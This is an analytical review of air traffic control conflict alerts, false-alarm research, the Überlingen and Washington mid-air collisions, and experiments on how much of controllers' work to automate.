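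Lengthening the look-ahead therefore produces fewer late warnings but more false alarms, much like lowering the criterion of a sonar aid. Better information about aircraft's planned paths improves sensitivity instead. Tang tested a prototype that used planned routes, standard altitude restrictions and controllers' altitude clearances. On a full day of real traffic at each of two US facilities, 85% of the existing system's alerts were false, and the prototype avoided them. In recorded simulations, 8% of the prototype's warnings about standard separation were false. These results are much better evidence about false alarms than about safety because Tang did not measure misses, on the grounds that nobody knows what path an aircraft would have taken without intervention.

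The prototype also requires controllers to type in any altitude clearance that the software can't infer from standard procedures. Allendoerfer and colleagues had argued against relying on such entries, because controllers would be least likely to keep them up to date in heavy traffic, when the alert matters most. The researchers preferred to take the information from digital messages between controllers and pilots, or from the aircraft's broadcasts.

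### How many alerts controllers needed

The FAA commissioned the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers obtained computer records from 22 facilities. The Atlanta en route centre alone recorded 4,911 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours, about 350 an hour across all its sectors.

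For each facility, the researchers mainly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts, then listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert. They could judge the controller's response to 607 conflict alerts.

| | En route | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts with usable recordings | 231 | 376 |
| Controller made no recorded response | 62% | 44% |
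| No response, or a response before the alert (estimate) | up to 87% | up to 81% |

The estimates in the last row add the alerts that got no response to those that came after the controller had already acted. When controllers did respond to an aircraft, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases. If 62% of en route alerts got no response and 67% of the other 38% came too late to prompt one, about 87% were unnecessary. Allendoerfer and colleagues call these nuisance alerts, meaning that they are correct by the software's rules but give the controller no useful information.

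The last row probably overstates the problem. An alert can still be useful after a controller has acted, because it can prompt the controller to check that the pilot has seen the other aircraft. Controllers repeated their traffic advisories to 133 aircraft, and for 56 of these the first repeat came after the alert. The choice of hours also matters, since sectors with unusually many alerts may have unusual traffic. More than half of the aircraft in the en route alerts were military, training or other special flights, many of which had arranged their manoeuvres with controllers beforehand. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, gives only the lower figures, 62% and 44%, as estimates of unnecessary alerts.

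Controllers rarely treated an alert as an emergency. When their first response to an aircraft came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory and 88 seconds for most instructions to change course, altitude or speed. The median was about 4 seconds in the three cases where the first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), another paper from the project, describes controllers who delay acting until they have more information. Waiting is sensible if they are watching the aircraft in the meantime, but the recordings can't show where they were looking.

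None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the selected hours led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of separation caused by a controller. This is reassuring about the alerts that got no response, but it also means the researchers never observed the kind of failure that prompted the study. Even if every alert were an independent test, finding no errors in 1,573 alerts would be compatible with an error rate as high as about 1 in 500 alerts.

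Allendoerfer and colleagues went further and doubted that the alerts helped much. They cited research suggesting that people do better without an aid whose reliability is below 70%, and noted that more than 80% of the alerts were unnecessary. But the two percentages measure different things, because reliability in that research is the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert. Conflicts are rare, so, as with mines on the seabed, most alerts can be false even when the software classifies nearly every pair of aircraft correctly.

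### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true ones?

The greater worry was a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people respond late or not at all to true ones. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought this likely, mainly because of evidence from other fields. In one study they cite, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of the alarms in operating rooms. This alone isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because the other alarms may not have needed a response.

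Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested for the effect directly. They used radar tracks from around 495 alerts at US en route centres to work out which alerts were false and whether an aircraft changed its path in response. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Their conference paper of the same year, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and puts the total at 497 alerts, 47% of them false.

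False alarms did not appear to have taught controllers to ignore true alerts. Centres with more false alarms had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the extra ones were true alerts, or that responses were slower. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not need to change the software substantially, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had wanted it to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority.

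The two sets of figures are easier to reconcile than the recommendations. An alert about a real conflict is true even if the controller is already dealing with it, but Allendoerfer and colleagues would count it as unnecessary. Wickens and colleagues also looked for changes in the aircraft's path, so they would have missed responses that consisted only of a traffic advisory. The projects may not be fully independent, because the FAA paid researchers at Wickens's company and at New Mexico State University to analyse data from the earlier study.

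The comparison covered only about five centres, so it could easily have missed a small cry-wolf effect, and its result applies only to en route control. At one FAA facility in the 1990s, somebody had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape, and even a controller who is willing to respond to every alert can't respond to one that is inaudible.

When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system to point it out but complied less with its alerts. This finding deserves more attention than it gets in the argument about false alarms. Wickens and colleagues suggested modifying the alert for these conflicts.

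### Why controllers differ from people in experiments

In laboratory studies, false alarms often reduce compliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor inside a target while they watched for conflicts on a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. In the second, the alarm had a lower threshold and made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were worth accepting because misses were more harmful.

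Only 22% of the alarms were false in the first experiment and 28% in the second. At the US centres, 28% to 58% were false, yet controllers showed no sign of neglecting true alerts. The share of false alarms alone therefore can't explain the difference.

A likely reason is that controllers check the traffic themselves, and a controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need to trust the alert to respond. Watching traffic is their main job, and the evidence that they usually act before the alert suggests that they do it well. The student pilots could also see the other aircraft, but had to neglect the cursor to look at them.

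The kind of false alarm probably matters as well. When data blocks flash because one aircraft is levelling off above another, the controller can see why at once. The aircraft really are close, so the alert doesn't suggest that the software is broken. It may even be a useful reminder to check that the upper aircraft levels off.

For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts recorded in 11 months at a West African control centre. The reviewers judged 313 to be false. In 229 cases, the system had failed to merge an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft was broadcasting, so it warned of a collision between the aircraft and its own duplicate. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all. The centre's controllers helped to cause some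 of the rest by closing an aircraft's flight record before it had left their airspace.

Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 27% said they suppressed these alarms because there were so many. The other 73% said they still analysed each alarm before acknowledging it, and 73% of all respondents said false alarms increased their workload. These answers fit the idea that absurd alarms do more damage than near-miss alarms, but they are self-reports, and two true alerts are far too few to test how controllers respond to real conflicts.

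Some systems have a lower rate. Kearney, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns*, cite 12% false alerts for a system used in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia. Definitions vary too much to rank countries, but controllers' experience of conflict alerts clearly depends on where they work.

The laboratory evidence is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that drivers ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings, and notes that some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. More false alarms won't necessarily reduce compliance, in a laboratory or a control room.

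### Alarms that show how likely or urgent a conflict is

An ordinary alert looks the same whether a collision is seconds away or two aircraft might pass slightly too close in two minutes. A graded alarm has several levels, which show either how probable the conflict is (a likelihood alarm) or how soon it will happen (an urgency alarm). Likelihood and urgency are related because predictions become more reliable as the event gets closer.

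Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed three levels based on urgency:

| Time until loss of separation | Display | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Red letters "CA" flash slowly above the call sign | Monitor; a traffic advisory is recommended |
| Short | The whole data block turns red and flashes slowly, with a slow, low tone | Give a traffic advisory; an instruction is recommended |
| Very short | The red block flashes fast, with a fast, high tone | Give an urgent warning and an instruction at once |

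This would allow a long look-ahead without a loud alarm for every distant possibility. They also suggested that a suppressed alert should return, like a snoozed alarm clock, if the conflict became more urgent or persisted for, for example, another 20 seconds.

A likelihood alarm would be harder to build. Its designers would need records of many similar encounters to estimate how often each kind ends in a loss of separation, but controllers prevent many of these losses by intervening.

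Experiments only moderately support graded alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study in which graded alarms improved responses to the alarm when people's other task was difficult, and a 2002 study in which graded alarms made a visual search more accurate. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, a three-level alarm was no better overall than a two-level one. In the first experiment, the three-level alarm made pilots faster when the cursor was easy to control and slower when it was hard, roughly the reverse of the 1988 result.

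The design of their alarm may explain the lack of benefit. The table, calculated from event counts, shows how often a real conflict followed each signal.

| Signal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 78% | 72% |
| Graded alarm, top level | 81% | 71% |
| Graded alarm, middle level | 48% | 50% |
| Graded alarm, silent | 28% | 14% |

The top level was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alarm, so it gave the pilots little extra reason to act quickly. The middle level was right about half the time, but about half of all the aircraft were in conflict anyway, so it gave them almost no information about whether there was a conflict.

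A graded conflict alert could have much more distinct levels, because a loss of separation predicted within 20 seconds is far more likely to happen than one predicted in two minutes. Designers could also trigger the louder levels earlier for conflicts that controllers find hard to visualise, since controllers are most likely to need help finding these.

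## The collisions at Überlingen in 2002 and Washington in 2025

When a controller overlooks a conflict, airliners still have the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground and gives instructions directly to the pilots. In the 2002 collision over southern Germany, TCAS and the controller gave one crew opposite instructions. In the 2025 collision beside Washington's National Airport, the airliner was too low for TCAS to give any instruction, and avoiding the collision depended mainly on a helicopter crew picking out the airliner's lights in the dark.

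### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and the time until its closest approach. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident bureau, the BFU, gives the alert thresholds for high altitude. Pilots get a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach, with a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on the display. They should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

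If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate over the radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Each pilot switches off the autopilot and has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, normally at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS gathers the information, analyses it and chooses the action, and the pilot carries it out.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude receive resolution advisories 35 seconds before they would meet. A crew that reacts after five seconds has 30 seconds left, enough to move 750 feet up or down. (Aircraft need a few seconds to reach the full rate, so the real distances would be a little smaller.)

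| Aircraft told to climb | Aircraft told to descend | Vertical gap when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 750 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

TCAS can cope with a crew that does nothing. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory cancels out the other crew's manoeuvre.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people died. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that part of German airspace from Zurich.

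Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15. (Times here are UTC, two hours behind local time.) Management had tolerated this practice for years. Technicians were changing how the centre divided its airspace, so the radar was running in a backup mode without the visual conflict alert. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system.

The remaining controller worked at two adjacent screens, each with its own radio frequency. One showed the Tupolev and the Boeing among the high-altitude traffic. He needed the other for an Airbus that was arriving late at Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. He tried seven times to phone the airport, but the backup telephone was faulty. An extra system manager on duty could have suggested an alternative, but nobody had told the controller that the manager was there.

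| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet, as cleared |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich at the same altitude, about 64 nautical miles from the Boeing |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff then try 11 times to phone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews get a traffic advisory, with the aircraft 10 miles apart |
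| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
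| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent"; the controller, now dealing with the Airbus, doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The loss of the visual alert mattered more than the fact that the audible one still worked. The visual alert normally appeared two minutes before two aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The Tupolev and the Boeing reached that distance at about 21:34:59, so the alert would have appeared at about 21:33. According to the BFU, the controller had until 21:33:49 to order a descent that would have preserved the required separation. The visual alert would have given him nearly 50 seconds to do so. The audible alert went off only when the aircraft were within 6.5 nautical miles, after he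 had ordered a descent.

Karlsruhe had a working alert but no authority over the two aircraft. Its controllers could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast one, because doing so would have caused confusion and it was unclear whether either crew was listening on that frequency.

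### Two commands that would each have worked alone

The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision. The aircraft would have avoided each other if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev followed the controller's late instruction, or if the Tupolev had climbed or stayed level while the Boeing descended. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the first two resolution advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

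The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS. The system sent no message to the ground, so he depended on the pilots to report an advisory by radio. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because others were using the frequency. His radar display updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

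In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight was the first to point out the conflict between TCAS and the controller. When he said that TCAS was indicating a climb, the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The instructor had ordered the descent before the controller finished speaking, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing a descent that had just begun. The controller's second call then ended the discussion. The crew followed a person's advice without resolving the contrary evidence from a machine, which is almost the opposite of automation bias.

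The rules at the time did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, allowed pilots to manoeuvre on a resolution advisory but also left them free to use their "best judgement". It warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but in an attachment to a mainly technical document. The TCAS manufacturer described the equipment as a backup to air traffic control, but its guide also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

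The Tupolev's manual was no clearer. It ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and presented the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, yet it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. A crew told to descend by a controller and then to climb by TCAS could not follow all of this. US and European guidance that gave the resolution advisory priority had no legal force for either aircraft. The Boeing's operator had based its training on the US guidance, and its crew had practised in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS and practised with it on the ground, but had no simulator training.

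The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if every crew follows a resolution advisory immediately. It reasoned that a pilot at that moment has no better basis for a decision than TCAS has. This was certainly true at Überlingen, where both crews probably saw the other aircraft before the collision but, at night and at high altitude, had no reference for judging its height or path. The controller also did not know which way TCAS had told each crew to go.

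### Changes to the rules and to TCAS

In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Controllers already had to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported an advisory, but the new rule also covers the seconds before the controller receives that report.

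Engineers also changed the logic. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory from "climb" to "descend", or the reverse, but only if one aircraft had moved more than 100 feet past the other in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met this condition because they were both descending within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Engineers had developed a modification called CP 112 before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it reversed the advisories, and the aircraft missed each other if the Boeing's crew obeyed the reversal.

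Version 7.1 of TCAS, which includes a later form of this modification, can detect that one crew is not following its advisory and that both aircraft are moving in the same direction. European rules required it on new airliners from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. The ICAO rule makes pilots more likely to obey, and the new logic lets TCAS recover if they don't.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

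American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching Washington's National Airport from the south. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route. To make room for departures, the tower controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. This took the jet across Route 4, where the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board.

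In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the analysis from the board's final report. As in Zurich, one controller was doing two jobs, here directing both helicopters and aeroplanes. The tower had enough staff to separate the positions, but the supervisor had left them combined. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft.

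The right-hand column below gives the NTSB's estimates for equipment that the aircraft did not carry or the crew were probably not using.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened | What other equipment could have done |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet; its instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear visually | |
| 59 | | A receiver for position broadcasts on the jet announces traffic ahead, low, at three miles |
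| 48 | | An app on the helicopter crew's tablets warns of the jet |
| About 26 | The tower's conflict alert begins | |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight | |
| 19 | The jet's TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a crew member's microphone blocks the key words | |
| 6 | The instructor suggests moving left, the side from which the jet is coming | |
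| 1 | The jet's pilots see the helicopter and pull up | |

The conflict alert sounded a tone, flashed "CA" on the radar display and listed the aircraft in red. Three algorithms can trigger this alert, some based on where the aircraft are heading and others on where they already are. The signal is the same for all three, so the controller had to work out for himself that this one was urgent. The last 18 minutes of recorded radar included five alerts, and controllers told investigators that alerts often concerned aircraft that were not in conflict.

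The NTSB cited the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues and warned that nuisance alerts can desensitise controllers. The accident is weak evidence for this, because the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began and spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. His words were a bigger problem than the delay. The rules called for a safety alert to both aircraft, giving the position of the traffic and an instruction such as a turn or a climb. Instead, he asked the helicopter a question, then gave it an instruction that its crew didn't hear in full, and he said nothing to the jet. The NTSB thought he chose the question because it took less mental effort when he was overloaded.

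Allendoerfer and colleagues had estimated that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to act on an alert, and the controller had about 26, so even a perfect response would have had little margin. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could still have allowed either crew to avoid the collision, which is plausible because a helicopter can turn quickly.

### What TCAS could do at 450 feet

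The jet's crew received their traffic advisory at a height of about 450 feet. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, so the crew could not get an instruction to climb. Its designers set this limit to reduce nuisance advisories with the technology of the time. The crew had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The voice warning did not give the other aircraft's direction, so to find it they would have had to check a display and then search outside while lining up with a runway. Many pilots at the same airline did not know the height below which resolution advisories stop.

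In NTSB simulations, ACAS Xa, the intended replacement for TCAS, gave the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. It has the same height limits, so it still gave no instruction. When the investigators changed it to allow these instructions, called resolution advisories, down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

The simulations do not show how many unnecessary climbs the lower limit would cause. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If many of these encounters triggered a climb instruction, pilots would abandon a lot of safe landings, and each abandoned landing would give the tower more traffic to handle. The NTSB therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study whether it can safely lower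 the limit, and to require the change only if it can.

The helicopter had no collision avoidance system or built-in traffic display. The crew's tablets could show traffic, but other pilots in the brigade said they rarely looked at them on low flights, and the tablets' sound did not reach their helmets. The helicopter was also not transmitting ADS-B, a signal that aircraft use to broadcast their own position. According to the NTSB, this did not contribute to the accident. The tower's radar and the jet's TCAS could both detect the helicopter through its transponder, and the jet had no ADS-B receiver.

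### See-and-avoid as an assigned task

Pilots have a general duty to see and avoid other aircraft. Around Washington, controllers had made this the main way of separating helicopters from airliners. When a helicopter pilot reports the other aircraft in sight and the controller approves visual separation, the pilot becomes responsible for keeping the two apart, and no minimum distance applies. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep them at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, and often hold helicopters back or send airliners round again.

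The helicopter instructor who accepted responsibility for keeping clear of the jet that night probably never saw the right aircraft. Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south, and from the helicopter they looked like points of light close together near the horizon. The jet was heading for runway 33, which only 5–7% of arrivals from the south used. The controller's first message included the word "circling", which would have hinted that the jet was not flying straight to runway 1, but poor radio reception cut the word out. The instructor replied almost immediately, and the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic if he knew it was far away.

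Later, the jet was outside the view of the night vision goggles unless the instructor turned his head. Two aircraft on a collision course also appear almost stationary to each other, so little movement catches the eye. Research that Homendy cites suggests that by day, at a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance of spotting the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact. The jet and the helicopter were flying in the dark and closed the last 1.05 nautical miles between them in 19 seconds, a closing speed of nearly 200 knots.

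The other safeguards did not make up for this weakness, because they also depended on a pilot seeing the other aircraft. The traffic advisory prompted the jet's pilots to look for traffic, and the conflict alert prompted the controller to ask whether the helicopter's pilots could see the jet. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 1,000, but if all three depend on a pilot finding one light among many, they can fail together nearly as often as any one of them fails.

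### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB named the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach as a probable cause, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). It also cited overreliance on visual separation, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The Black Hawk was above 200 feet, probably because its altimeters, though within their permitted tolerances, read about 100 feet too low.

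The board made 50 recommendations. The main ones about alerts and displays were:

| Limit | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| All the tower's conflict alerts look and sound alike | Make them reflect the severity of the conflict, and train controllers to use them |
| "Traffic, traffic" does not tell pilots where to look | Announce the direction, relative height and distance, and whether the traffic is climbing or descending |
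| TCAS symbols do not show which way traffic is moving | Add symbols that show direction |
| Many aircraft cannot receive position broadcasts | Require a receiver and a traffic display with audible alerts, on military aircraft too |
| Helicopters have no collision avoidance system of their own | Finish the standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, and require it around the busiest airports |
| Resolution advisories stop near the ground | Fit the newer system to airliners, and study a lower limit |
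| Nobody can tell when one radio call has blocked another | Introduce equipment that warns of blocked calls |

Graded conflict alerts, which Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed in 2007, are a sensible change. But they would have helped little here unless the first level had come well before the existing alert, since the controller responded quickly anyway. The display and the broadcast receiver would have helped more, because they could have warned the crews directly, up to a minute ahead. In simulation, ACAS Xr on the helicopter cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, even with the present height limits on the jet.

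### Was it simply human error?

Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* summarized the German findings by naming human error as the primary cause. This is true of both accidents if it means that the aircraft would not have collided without people's mistakes. At Überlingen, the BFU identified two immediate causes. Air traffic control in Zurich noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory. In Washington, the controller did not give the required safety alert, and the instructor reported seeing an aircraft that he had not identified.

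The word "simply" implies the stronger claim that the arrangements were sound and the people were at fault. One test is whether other competent people in the same positions would probably have done better. At Washington, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 that included the collision site exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contain 348 encounters within 500 feet between aeroplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the tower had proposed moving or closing this part of Route 4, but the FAA did not act. The crew's height and quick reply were therefore not unusual.

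The evidence from Überlingen is less direct. The Zurich controller was working alone both on the night of the collision and during a loss of separation in 2001, and the BFU saw a common weakness in having nobody there to catch a mistake. The earlier incident might otherwise suggest that he was the weak point. The BFU judged that he was not in a position to do all his tasks safely on the night of the collision. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance and simulator training, and they followed their advisory within seconds. One comparison can't prove that training made the difference, particularly since the controller gave the Boeing's crew no contrary instruction, but it counts against blaming the Tupolev's crew alone.

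Counting the decisions of managers and route designers as human error too could save the claim, but it would then be true of almost every accident and give no guidance on what to change. Blaming systemic failure has a similar weakness. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the Washington collision to failures in airspace design and oversight, but a proper safety alert might still have prevented it.

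The two accidents also needed different remedies. At Überlingen the Tupolev's crew had two clear commands and no settled rule for choosing between them, so giving TCAS priority dealt with the central problem. That rule would not have helped at Washington, where TCAS could not issue a command and the controller's only useful command did not get through. The surest remedy there was to keep helicopters off that part of the river when jets were using runway 33. The FAA removed that stretch from the helicopter route charts six weeks after the collision.

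## Experiments on how much of a controller's work to automate

Controllers try to resolve conflicts several minutes ahead with an ordinary turn or change of altitude, so that neither a conflict alert nor TCAS is triggered. Software can help at this stage by predicting which aircraft will come too close to each other. It can also suggest an instruction, or even send it. Each step saves the controller work but also removes some of the activity that helps the controller stay aware of the traffic. Experiments have tried to measure both effects.

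### Controllers with a tool that predicts conflicts

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-prediction tool with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic flew under Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. This makes conflicts harder to foresee because pilots may turn or climb without instructions from the controller. The tool was reliable in the first experiment and sometimes wrong in the second.

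With the reliable tool, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than when they worked by hand. With the imperfect tool, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no tool. This was probably because they relied on the tool, since a controller whose tool has been right all session has good reason to look first at the pairs of aircraft it lists.

The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. The study had 20 controllers, and the improvement with a working tool was clear (p = 0.01), but the difference after the failure could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). The unreliable condition also always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm, or tiredness may have added to it. Presenting only one failure was a strength of the design. People often miss an automatic system's first failure and then catch later ones,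 so an experiment with a dozen failures mostly measures how people perform when they expect failures.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested whether misses or false alarms by the automation harm performance more. The controllers in the study were responsible for only some of the aircraft, while others manoeuvred freely. They detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect, and it tended to be worse when the automation was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal. This tendency fits the earlier result with student pilots, who coped better with extra false alarms than with extra misses.

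The controllers felt more confident about working without the automation after using the imperfect version than after using the reliable one, though their ratings of trust did not differ. The greater confidence could be useful, since someone who expects to take over has a reason to keep following the traffic.

Controllers also have to monitor a new tool. In a simulation with professional controllers, more automation increased workload, as did more traffic. More automation also led the data controller, who assists the controller talking to the aircraft, to look less at the radar display and more at the tool. Expert observers still tended to rate the controllers' performance higher with more automation.

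### The trade-off between routine work and failures

These tools only predict conflicts, and *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* points out that findings about alerting may not apply to a system that also advises the controller how to resolve them. The best-known attempt at a general answer is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from several fields, including air traffic control. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), its main result is that more automation helps while it works and makes matters worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

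Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by people's results. Two versions tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. The researchers measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every step goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no pattern. If the most automated of three versions gives better results than the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82.

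| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it will do next. Here the term also covers errors that suggest a lack of awareness, such as following wrong advice. The published p-value for workload is 0.056, but the published test statistic (−1.28, from 12 experiments) gives about 0.11.

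Only the result in the first row is secure. The tests covered only effects in the predicted direction, which is legitimate for a prediction made in advance, but ordinary two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for takeover and 0.10 for awareness. Tau also measures an effect's consistency, not its size. A tool that raises detection from 90% to 91% and one that raises it from 50% to 90% both score +1 if the differences are significant. A small experiment can score 0 even when the effect is large, because it has too few participants to detect it.

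The air traffic studies in the set disagree. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* compared collision detection at several levels of automation and found one of the steepest declines in awareness, a tau of −0.91. Metzger and Parasuraman's study scored zero on every measure, including routine performance and workload, which had improved with their reliable tool. It isn't clear why.

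### Who chooses the action

The most important result for designers is that when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action, routine performance tended to improve but taking over by hand tended to get worse. Six of the 18 experiments compared versions on both sides of this step, and their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over by hand. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action makes people take in the situation, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have only read. They advised designers who are worried about takeover to keep the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

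The figure of −0.90 rests on less evidence than it seems to, because only two of the six experiments measured manual takeover, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey, two of the four researchers who did the meta-analysis, had worked on both experiments. The result may well be right, but other researchers need to replicate it with other tasks.

Some other experiments had similar results. In a simulated air traffic task in which control alternated between person and machine, people did better during the manual periods after the machine had been gathering or analysing information. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment in which the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task with this division than with full automation.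 Both automated versions produced fewer tracking errors than manual control, so partial automation provided much of the benefit of automation.

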